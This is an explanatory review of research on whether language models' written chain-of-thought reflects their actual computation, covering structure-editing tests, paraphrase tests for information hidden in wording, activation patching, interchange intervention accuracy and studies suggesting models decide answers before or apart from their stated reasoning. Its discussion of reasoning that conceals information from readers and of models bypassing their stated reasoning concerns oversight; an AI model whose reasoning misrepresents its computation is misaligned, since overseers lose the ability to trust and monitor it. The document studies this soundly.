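When free-form reasoning is edited, it is often unclear what answer should follow. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the final decision. In a chemistry grading task, for example, the model fills in a list of weighted true-or-false items and the grade is the sum of the weights, so flipping an item implies one specific new grade. They tested 12 models, all without a separate reasoning mode, on four such tasks.

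They first checked whether the model's decision matched its own structure. Then they edited the structure, left the original question in place, and asked for the decision again. If the model had produced a wrong structure, they corrected it, and if it had produced a right one, they introduced a change. The strict score counts an item only when the decision fits the structure both before and after the edit. The averages over the 12 models were as follows:

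| Task | Structure edited | Fits before the edit | Fits before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | True-or-false rubric | 63% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | Database-style query | 29% | 22% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | Values of variables at each step | 46% | 23% |

On fact-checking, almost a quarter of the items looked faithful until the structure was changed. The most striking drop was on program output, where the largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74% to 16%. Somov and colleagues infer that models with strong coding ability can compute the output from the program itself, without using the edited values. This fits the pattern Lanham and colleagues found with model size. In the grading task, however, where a model needs the rubric to work out the grade, larger models tended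 to follow the edits better.

Models also tended to follow changes that made a correct structure wrong more readily than changes that corrected a wrong one. Fixing a model's decision by fixing its reasoning depends on the second kind of change.

The standard prompt could explain some of these failures. It did not mention that anyone might edit the structure, so a model could treat a contradiction between the structure and the question as an error to ignore. Somov and colleagues tried telling models to give the structure priority, with mixed results. The strongest instruction raised Qwen3-8B's strict score from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

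A model may also fail because it applies the rule badly. To test this, Somov and colleagues let eight of the models pass the structure to an external tool that computed the decision. The gap between the two scores fell below 3 points in most cases, and they conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. That makes sense for adding up a rubric, but less so for program output, where they attribute the failures to bypassing. With the tool, a model only has to copy the edited structure into its request, so its success doesn't show that the structure would guide an answer the model worked out itself.

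### Why a changed answer is ambiguous too

When rewording changes an answer, the rewriter may have changed more than the wording. In an example from Lanham and colleagues about light and sound, the original reasoning ends by stating that the correct answer is choice (C), while the reworded version ends by saying that light and sound differ in many fundamental ways and names no option. The example doesn't mark where the rewritten part stops and the model's own continuation begins, so either the rewriter or the model could have dropped the conclusion. Liu and colleagues repeated their test with a second rewriter to guard against the quirks of a single one, and got similar scores. This check is useful, but two rewriters with similar instructions could still omit the same content.

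Answers can also change by chance. Suppose a researcher takes the first half of each chain of thought, has the model continue from it again, and finds that 85% of the final answers match the originals. When the same halves are reworded, 80% match, so paraphrase consistency is 80%. But 15 of the 20 points of disagreement appear without any rewording, which leaves only 5 to explain.

Those 5 points don't mean that rewording affected 5% of the problems. If it always changes the answer where it has an effect, it affected about 6% of them, since 0.85 × 0.94 ≈ 0.80. If it only lowers agreement from 85% to 50% on those problems, it affected about 14%. The difference may also be an accident of sampling. With 200 problems, and treating the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error is

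√(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the data are compatible with no effect at all. With 2,000 problems it narrows to roughly 3 to 7.

Von Recum and colleagues require at least five of eight continuations to be correct, which filters out stray errors but also shrinks real effects. If each continuation is right 90% of the time, a model passes on 99.5% of problems. If rewording lowers that to 80%, the model still passes on 94.4%, so a 10-point fall in accuracy appears as a fall of about 5 points in robustness.

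Han et al. and Somov et al. turned random sampling off, so the model always chose its most likely next token. Repeated runs should then give the same answer, but a very small change in the text can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses. A harmless edit of similar size is therefore a better baseline than a repeated run in such experiments.

Even a large effect that survives these checks would show only that the model is sensitive to wording. Concealment also requires the wording to carry information about the answer that a reader would miss. For instance, removing a model's expressions of doubt can make it less accurate even though those expressions hid nothing. A stable answer does not rule out concealment either, because a faithful paraphrase could preserve information that the model encodes in the content of its reasoning.

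### A test for one failure

Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing as one of several tests, not as proof of faithfulness. They describe their approach as "defense-in-depth", with each test meant to rule out one kind of failure. They tested for post-hoc reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and by adding mistakes to it. To test whether the model was using the extra tokens for hidden computation, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. On this view, the paraphrase test only has to detect information encoded in the wording, and other tests are meant to detect a model that ignores its reasoning.

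This is a fair reply, but it makes the paraphrase result depend on the other results. Rewording can only provide evidence against encoding on problems where the reasoning affects the answer, which were a minority on most tasks in the original experiment. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of possible failures may be incomplete and that they had no separate way to find out how the model really reached its answers.

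## How is the accuracy of an activation intervention calculated?

Intervention accuracy is the share of activation interventions that produce the predicted answer. An activation intervention changes the numbers the model has computed from the text but leaves the text itself unchanged. When a researcher edits a written step instead, the model can detect that the edited text contradicts the problem.

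### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two inputs. The base input is the problem whose answer the researcher tries to change, and the source input supplies the replacement activations. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the source input and save its activations at a chosen layer and set of token positions, which together make up the site.
2. Run the model on the base input and record its answer.
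3. Run the model on the base input again, but overwrite the activations at the site with the saved ones. Let the model compute everything that depends on them, and read the output.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If patching activations from the first prompt into the model's run on the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, the patched part of the network is probably important for producing the answer. Zhang and Nanda call the source prompt "clean" and the base prompt "corrupted", because their patch restores an answer that changing the prompt had removed. Other researchers patch in the opposite direction.

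If an intervention switches the output from Rome to Paris, the activations might represent the landmark, the city or the finished answer. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher needs inputs for which each would produce a different output.

### Predicting the new answer

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a complicated system such as a neural network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used it to test hypotheses about what networks compute. They write each hypothesis as a causal model, meaning a few variables and a rule for calculating each one from the others, and match each variable with a site in the network. Then they replace a variable's value in the causal model and the activations at the matching site in the network, and compare the two outputs.

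Their simplest example is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we hypothesize that it computes (a + b) + c and stores a + b at a particular site. The base input is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and the source input is 5 + 1 + 7 = 13. In the causal model, replacing the base's value of a + b with the source's changes it from 5 to 6 and leaves c at 4, so the counterfactual answer is 10. The researcher then copies the activations at the site from the source run into the base run. The intervention succeeds if the network outputs 10. If the site held the final answer instead, the output would be 13, and if it held only a, the output would be 5 + 3 + 4 = 12.

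One success is weak evidence, however, because the swap would also give 10 if the network computed a + (b + c) and the site held b + c, since 2 + (1 + 7) = 10. The source 5 + 1 + 8 distinguishes the two hypotheses, because swapping a + b still gives 10 while swapping b + c gives 11. The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network only if their outputs agree for every base and source. Even then, the site might hold a and b separately, with the addition happening later. No swap at this site could reveal this, because copying both numbers has the same effect as copying their sum.

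### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match a causal model perfectly, so researchers report how often the two agree. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, which comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). For swaps with one source each,

IIA = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[M(bᵢ; L ← sᵢ) = H(bᵢ; Z ← sᵢ)].

The symbols have the following meanings:

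- N is the number of swaps, and bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source inputs of swap i.
- M is the neural network and L is the site. M(bᵢ; L ← sᵢ) is the network's output on the base when the activations at L come from the source run.
- H is the hypothesised causal model and Z is the variable matched with L. H(bᵢ; Z ← sᵢ) is the causal model's output on the base when Z takes its value from the source.
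- 1[…] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in the formula for paraphrase consistency.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and source are always the same input, because the swap then changes nothing. Their definition also includes the distribution of swaps, so the same network, site and hypothesis can get different scores if researchers draw their pairs differently.

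This matters because some swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 1 + 4 + 7, a + b is 5 in both, so the predicted answer stays at 9. Suppose 80 of 200 swaps are like this. A site with no effect on the output will match the prediction on all 80, for an IIA of 80/200 = 40%. If another site matches on those 80 and on 60 of the 120 swaps that should change the answer, its IIA is 140/200 = 70%, although it matches on only half of the swaps that should make a difference.

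Geiger and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by concentrating on "impactful" pairs, for which the causal model predicts a changed output. A site with no effect scores zero on these pairs. Using only these pairs is enough for arithmetic, where a disturbed network is unlikely to produce the predicted number by chance. But with yes-or-no answers, a site where any disturbance flips the output would score 100% on impactful pairs, so a researcher also needs to check the pairs where the answer should stay the same.

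IIA is also an average, so you can't tell from it whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in certain inputs. The 2021 study used a stricter score. For each site, the researchers took 1,000 language-inference examples, ran all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group in which every swap worked in both directions. The causal model holds without exception within such a group, but the experiment takes a lot of computation because the number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples.

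### Swapping a written step

To apply this to a chain of thought, a researcher treats the written reasoning as the hypothesised causal model. The variable is the value that a step states, and the site is the activations at that step's tokens. In the triangle example, the researcher replaces the activations at the 13 in the first problem's reasoning with those at the 17 in the second's, then lets the model continue. The text still reads 13, but if the hypothesis is correct, the model should answer 34.

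Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built a set of 250 problems for this purpose. Each prompt lists facts about invented words, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model must follow a series of two to six relations from a starting word and write the result of each lookup as a numbered step. For every step, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step leads to a different word. Other facts in the original prompt connect that word to a new final answer, so the model can still work out the counterfactual answer from that prompt. The invented words prevent it from using facts it learned in training.

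The researchers save the activations where the model states the new word, insert them where it states the original word in the unmodified problem, and let the model write the remaining steps. They call a step causally load-bearing if the final answer switches to the predicted one. If the answer changes to anything else, they count it as disrupted. Because the predicted answer always differs from the original, a site with no effect would score zero.

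This design can count a swap as a success when it only carries over a finished answer. The changed prompt differs from the original in only one fact, so its final answer is the same as the target. If the model had already worked out that answer by the time it wrote the step, and had stored it at those tokens, the swap would produce the target. In the triangle example, the same problem would be visible because the model would answer 40 instead of 34.

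The choice of layer also matters. A patch can only affect computations in later layers, so it has no effect if the model has already read the step's value from an earlier layer. A patch in the first few layers comes close to replacing the word itself, because activations there still mostly reflect the input token. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane use a layer between these extremes for their main result.

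### Degradation and recovery

Many patching studies measure degradation rather than predict a new answer. The CoT Mediation Index, for example, compares the degradation from patching reasoning tokens with that from matched control patches.

Normalised recovery is common in research on circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use it to study how models answer multiple-choice questions:

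recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt).

Each term is the logit of the clean prompt's answer in one of the three runs. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. If the logit is 12 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run and 10 in the patched run, recovery is (10 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.75, which means the patch restored three quarters of the lost score.

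Wong and colleagues follow earlier circuit research in calling this quantity "faithfulness". It does not measure whether a model's stated reasoning matches its computation, so it has little in common with the faithfulness of a chain of thought. In their experiments, the model answers without writing any reasoning.

In the triangle example, the base answer is 30, the source answer is 40, and swapping the hypotenuse should give 34. The source counts as the clean run here, so recovery measures how far the patch moves the model towards 40 rather than 34.

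| Answer after the patch | Intervention accuracy | Degradation of 30 | Recovery of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Success | High | Probably low |
| 40 | Failure | High | High |
| 31 | Failure | High | Probably low |
| 30 | Failure | Low or moderate | Probably low |

High degradation shows that something at the site matters to the answer, provided that patches elsewhere do less damage. It doesn't show what the site contains, because 34, 40 and 31 count equally. High recovery shows that the site carries enough information to restore a particular answer, but that information could be an intermediate value or the answer itself. If the two prompts differ only in the value under study, the source's answer and the counterfactual answer are the same, so recovery and intervention accuracy test for the same answer.

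High intervention accuracy is stronger evidence for a hypothesis than low accuracy is against it. High accuracy means the model behaves as if the site held the hypothesised variable, although another causal model could make the same predictions. Low accuracy may mean that the hypothesis is wrong or that the researcher patched the wrong site. Intervention accuracy also ignores partial effects. If a patch raises the probability of the predicted answer, 34, from almost nothing to 0.4 while 30 remains at 0.5, the swap counts as a failure, but a measure based on logits would show the change.

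### The choice of prompts and scores

Zhang and Nanda tested how much such results depend on the details of the method. They first compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the model's representation of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". When they studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. A researcher who used only noise would have concluded that recall was much more concentrated in those layers.

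Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise creates activations unlike any the model normally computes. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions, copy the right name to the end. On normal sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The researchers then restored the clean activations of the heads that guide these copying heads. This recovered the full difference between the two names' logits after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise had therefore damaged the copying mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement wherever possible. For a written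 step, this means taking the activations from another problem that the model has worked through.

They also prefer the difference between two answers' logits to the probability of one answer. In the name experiment, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 after corruption, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The probability measure therefore missed a head that lowers the correct name's score, which the logit difference detected. The logit difference is also unaffected by a component that raises the scores of all names equally. For the triangle, it would be the logit of 34 minus the logit of 30.

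Their last recommendation is to patch single layers before trying several at once. Patching a window of 3, 5 or 10 layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers' individual effects, so a joint result can't be attributed to any one layer. They tested models with at most 6 billion parameters on short completions. When a model writes several more steps after a patch, the next token's logits may show no effect even though the final answer changes, so a researcher has to let the model finish.

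### Learning which part of an activation to swap

An activation at one token contains much more than the value a step states. It may also carry information about the sentence, the problem and what comes next, so swapping the whole vector transfers all of this at once. Swapping a few neurons (individual numbers in the vector) often fails too, because networks can spread one variable over many neurons.

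Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its two neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. The network adds the neurons, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive:

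- For (false, true), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. The result is −1.20, so the output is "false".
- For (true, true), they are 0.60 and 1.28. The result is 0.08, so the output is "true".

If the first neuron held the first input, copying its value from the second run into the first would give "true", but the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the result is 0.08, which is "true", as the causal model predicts. The first input is therefore encoded across more than one neuron.

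Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. If h_b and h_s are the activations at the site in the base and source runs, the new activation is

h′ = R⁻¹[m ⊙ Rh_s + (1 − m) ⊙ Rh_b],

where R is the rotation, R⁻¹ undoes it, m is a list of ones and zeros marking which coordinates to swap, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A training procedure adjusts R until the patched network's outputs match the causal model's predictions as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

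Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS to learn the number of coordinates as well, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. It was right 85% of the time. They then compared four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them:

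| What the causal model represents | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two prices as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A swap can separate these hypotheses. Suppose the base amount is $9.50 and the source amount is $1.00, and Alpaca should say no to both. The base amount is already above the lower price, so if Alpaca represents the two comparisons separately, copying "below the upper price" from the source into the base should produce a yes, which neither run gives on its own.

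An IIA of 0.72 is only 0.12 above what Wu and colleagues got with a random rotation. The last two random-rotation baselines are higher because the swaps often leave the correct label unchanged, which inflates scores as in the arithmetic example. The best scores are also maxima over many layers, token positions and training runs, which favours high values. It is fairer to compare rotations at one fixed site, where the model with both comparisons scored 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one.

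According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable would mean that every possible intervention has the same effect in the causal model and the network. Wu and colleagues add that other causal models might still be correct too. In the original DAS paper, for example, a network that judges whether one sentence entails another reached 100% IIA for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further rotation could split the same coordinates almost perfectly into representations of the two individual words. The network was storing both words, much like a site that holds a and b without adding them. A failed search is also inconclusive, because the network may encode the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or may use an algorithm that nobody has thought to test.

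### Controls

A score for one site means little without scores from the same method where there should be no effect and where there should be a large one.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane insert the same activations at random positions outside the step. This measures how often the target answer appears just because its activations are somewhere in the run. If random positions work as well as the step's own tokens, the result is not evidence that the model reads the value from that step. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) instead injects randomly generated activations, which tests whether the content of the patch matters. But random activations may disrupt a model just because they are unusual, as in Zhang and Nanda's noise experiments.

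As a positive control, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patch the fact in the prompt that determines the step, then have the model rewrite its whole chain of thought. This estimates the highest score the method can reach. If patching steps scores 55% and patching the prompt fact scores 95%, many steps probably have little influence on the answer. If patching the prompt fact scores only 60%, the 55% is close to that maximum, and most of the failures probably come from the method.

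They also patch after the model has given its answer, when the patch can't change that answer. A score above zero here would mean the code has a mistake, such as patching the wrong positions. In another control, they insert a word that comes from a different problem and doesn't appear in the current prompt's facts. The model can't look anything up from this word, so it has no new answer to reach. If it gives the inserted word as its answer, the patch is putting that word directly into the output. This control is especially important for the last step of a problem, where the inserted word is itself the target and direct copying would count as a success.

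Studies often keep only problems that the model solves without intervention, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does. This is sensible because researchers predict the answer by assuming that the model can carry out the remaining steps, but the results then apply only to solved problems. Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 problems that Alpaca got wrong. The best IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.71, but the pattern across sites remained similar, which suggests that Alpaca used much the same mechanism on these problems.

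Finally, researchers need to test on items they did not use to choose the site or learn the rotation. Alpaca's rotation has 16.8 million parameters, enough to find an alignment that fits the training swaps by chance. Wu and colleagues trained one rotation on prices between $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it on prices between $2.51 and $5.51. Its best IIA was 0.94 in training and 0.95 in testing. When they ran the same search on a model with random weights, some sites reached 69%, but the score fell to zero on the new tests. Researchers who swap whole activations without learning a rotation should also choose the layer on one set of problems and report the score on another, since the best of 30 layers will score well partly by chance.

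## What have activation interventions found about written reasoning?

Tan's *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* (2023) is an early application of causal abstraction to written reasoning. Arithmetic suits the method because each step contains a number, so a researcher can work out how changing that number should change the answer. Later researchers have often used degradation measures instead.

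### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, introduced the CoT Mediation Index (CMI) to estimate how much an answer depends on the activations at the reasoning tokens in particular. They run a model on two prompts for the same question, one with reasoning text and one without. At a chosen layer, they replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning, and record how far the log-probability of a reference answer drops. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning and average over several draws. If the probability rises, they count the drop as zero. Writing D for the drop from the reasoning tokens and K for the drop from the control tokens,

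CMI = max(0, D − K) / (D + K).

With drops of 0.9 and 0.3, CMI is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. If D + K is below 0.0001, CMI is set to zero, and if it is between 0.0001 and 0.001, the formula divides by 0.001 instead.

The index is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is. A log-probability drop of 0.9 cuts the answer's probability to about 41% of its original value. Drops of 0.0009 and 0.0003 also give a CMI of 0.5, although the larger drop lowers the probability by less than 0.1%. A high CMI therefore means that the reasoning tokens matter more than the control tokens, but both may matter very little.

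Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. They averaged CMI over all layers, and also counted the layers with a positive value:

| Model | Mean CMI | Layers with a positive CMI, average per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
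| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 5.14% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, and the published table also lists the same number of layers and the same three active layers for both models. Two models from different developers are unlikely to match on all of this, so one row is probably a copying error.

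Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored much higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the higher score to the smaller model's training for reasoning. That may be right, but the two models differ in size as well as training, and the layer-by-layer heatmaps behind the comparison cover only 20 prompts.

A more serious problem is that the models didn't write the reasoning. The prompt lists facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, followed by the phrase "Let's think step by step" and the answer. The experiment therefore tests whether a model uses background information it was given. A model that has already learned the facts could score close to zero even if it relies heavily on its own chains of thought.

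The patches also have weaknesses. Both prompts start with the same question, and in these models an activation depends only on the text up to its position. A control patch on a question token therefore replaces an activation with an identical one and has no effect. The prompt without reasoning puts the answer right after the question, so some of the activations inserted at the reasoning positions may carry the answer. That would make the reasoning look less important than it is.

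The results on TruthfulQA look more dramatic, but the model had no written reasoning to bypass. The "with reasoning" prompt for this dataset contains only the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no actual steps. For each of ten questions about common misconceptions, the researchers measured CMI once for the true answer and once for a popular myth. Of the 20 values, 17 were zero and the largest was 0.0092. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe this as near-total bypass of the reasoning.

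On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the prompts did include worked solutions. DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot model, had an average CMI of 0.37 over 20 problems, ranging from zero on 5 of them to 0.87 on another. Its average on StrategyQA was 0.0137, so the task and prompt can affect CMI more than the differences between most of the models in the table.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also warn that a low CMI at one layer does not prove that the model bypassed its reasoning, because it may have read the reasoning at an earlier layer. This can't easily explain Qwen3-4B's CMI, which is zero at every layer. But that result only shows that the supplied facts made no special difference on 20 questions.

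### Moving activations from reasoning runs into direct answers

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched activations in the opposite direction, from a run with reasoning into a run without it. They gave two models the 1,319 GSM8K test problems twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for only the final number. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without, and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2% and 19.8%. The researchers then copied the activation at a single token of the written reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every reasoning token at about half the layers.

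At least one patch produced the correct answer on 99.5% of problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. For Llama, this includes 205 of the 211 problems it had answered incorrectly with its own reasoning. But each problem allows many attempts, such as 3,200 for a 200-token chain of thought patched at 16 layers. If each of those patches independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the correct answer, at least one would succeed on about 96% of problems.

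The success rate of individual patches is more informative. Depending on the layer, it ranged from 18% to 33% for Llama and from 24% to 35% for Qwen, so most patches failed, but patching still produced the correct answer more often than the direct-answer prompt alone. The content of the activation also mattered. Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches on 100 problems and replaced each activation with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% of these patches still led to the correct answer.

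The patched activations could carry part of the solution, as Mehrafarin and colleagues argue, or something closer to a signal to start reasoning. Several of their results favour the second explanation. When a patch made Llama write out full reasoning again, its answer was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only a final answer, which was barely better than with no patch. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than those from the last quarter (34% against 22% for Llama), although much less of the problem has been solved by then. Activations from verbs worked 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the results of calculations and 13% for the numbers that went into them. If the patches mainly carried intermediate results, we would expect the opposite.

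In one of their examples, a woman feeds each of 3 cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how many days 720 grams will last. Llama's original reasoning left out the number of cats and gave 6 as the answer. The researchers copied the activation at the word "need", the thirteenth token of that reasoning, into the direct-answer run. The model then wrote new reasoning, divided 720 by 3 × 120, and correctly answered 2. The original reasoning had barely begun at "need", so the patch may just have given the model a second attempt.

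Some late activations seem to contain an answer. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, which leaves little room for new reasoning, activations from the last quarter recovered the most problems. But the researchers had to search at least 50 combinations of token and layer to reach that level. When the model could write more, the best single location in the first quarter recovered 71% to 80% of problems.

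Both runs use the same problem, so the direct-answer prompt already contains everything needed to work out the answer. A correct answer after the patch therefore can't show where the solution came from. An interchange intervention, which would take the activation from a different problem and predict a new answer, would better test whether the written steps carry the values they state.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein also moved information into a run without reasoning, but they used sparse autoencoders to swap parts of an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept, whereas a single neuron often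 responds to several unrelated ones. A researcher can change a few features, turn the list back into an activation, and let the model continue.

Chen and colleagues did this in two models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K. In the larger model, swapping in features from the chain-of-thought run consistently raised the log-probability of the correct answer. In one setting, swapping only two features raised it by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25. In the smaller model, the swaps had no reliable benefit and often lowered the probability. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

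This conclusion goes too far, because the patch came at the final token of the prompt, in layer 2, before the models had written any reasoning. The "chain-of-thought" prompt contained three worked examples and then the question, while the other prompt contained only the question. The experiment shows that worked examples put useful information into the larger model's activations, but not that a stated chain of thought matches the model's computation.

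In the larger model, randomly chosen features also often helped more than the features that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the useful information is spread widely, but it could also result from how they built the features. They trained one autoencoder on activations from the chain-of-thought prompts and a separate one on the rest, so features with the same number in the two autoencoders need not represent the same concept. If they compared features by number, the largest differences may not have identified the most important concepts.

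### Answers before the reasoning and answers during it

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked whether a model has its answer before it writes anything. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks, each with two possible answers: spotting anachronisms, checking simple logical deductions, judging whether a social action is acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

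For each task, they collected activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and they predicted the model's answer from how closely a new activation pointed along it. They scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

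In a separate check on problems that the models had answered correctly, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer. Averaged over the five models, the results were as follows:

| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
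| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 | 7% | 68% |
| Social judgements | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports sentences | 0.910 | 9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 | 6% | 32% |

Next, Cox and colleagues tried to push the model away from its correct answer by adding a multiple of the "yes" direction to its activations or subtracting it, a technique known as steering. Steering changed more than half of the answers in many settings, and it always worked better than adding a random direction of the same length. Random directions also changed a noticeable share of answers, approaching 50% in the smaller models, which is the error rate of guessing between two options.

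The steering results are weaker evidence than the predictions that the model chose its answer before reasoning. Cox and colleagues found the direction in activations from before the reasoning, but applied it at every token the model wrote afterwards, including the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model's state before the reasoning had already determined it.

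The steered models sometimes invented a false premise and argued from it, and sometimes stated true premises but drew the opposite conclusion. For example, one was told that limes are the cheapest of three fruits, repeated that fact, and then judged "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that in such cases the model doesn't use its written reasoning to reach its answer. But here too, the steering was still active when the model chose its answer, so it could have influenced that choice directly. In a sample of 200 steered responses, a language model rated only 20% as non sequiturs from true premises and 24% as valid arguments from a false premise. It rated 54% as having both faults, which looks more like general confusion.

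Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using symbolic arithmetic problems. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt included three solved examples to show the models how to write their reasoning. For this problem, they would restate the equations, work out B = 5, substitute it, and give A = 6. The models solved almost all the problems.

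Kudo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the values of A and B from the activations at every token and layer. On problems like this one, classifiers for Qwen2.5-7B identified A with at most 18% accuracy before the reasoning began, and B with at most 51%. During the reasoning, accuracy for both rose to about 100%, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Accuracy never exceeded 44% for a value that the problem mentioned but that wasn't needed to solve it, so the models apparently didn't work it out in an easily readable form.

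They then patched activations between different problems. In one example, the base problem is A = 2 + B with B = 1 + 3, so B is 4 and A is 6. The source problem is A = 1 + B with B = 2 + 4, so B is 6 and A is 7. They replaced the activations for one whole equation, four layers at a time, left the text unchanged, and checked whether the next value switched to the one from the source. Patching the written reasoning often had this effect, while patching the question rarely did. For instance, to change the value the model wrote for B, they had to patch the line of reasoning just before it. Patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-7B and a weak effect in some other models.

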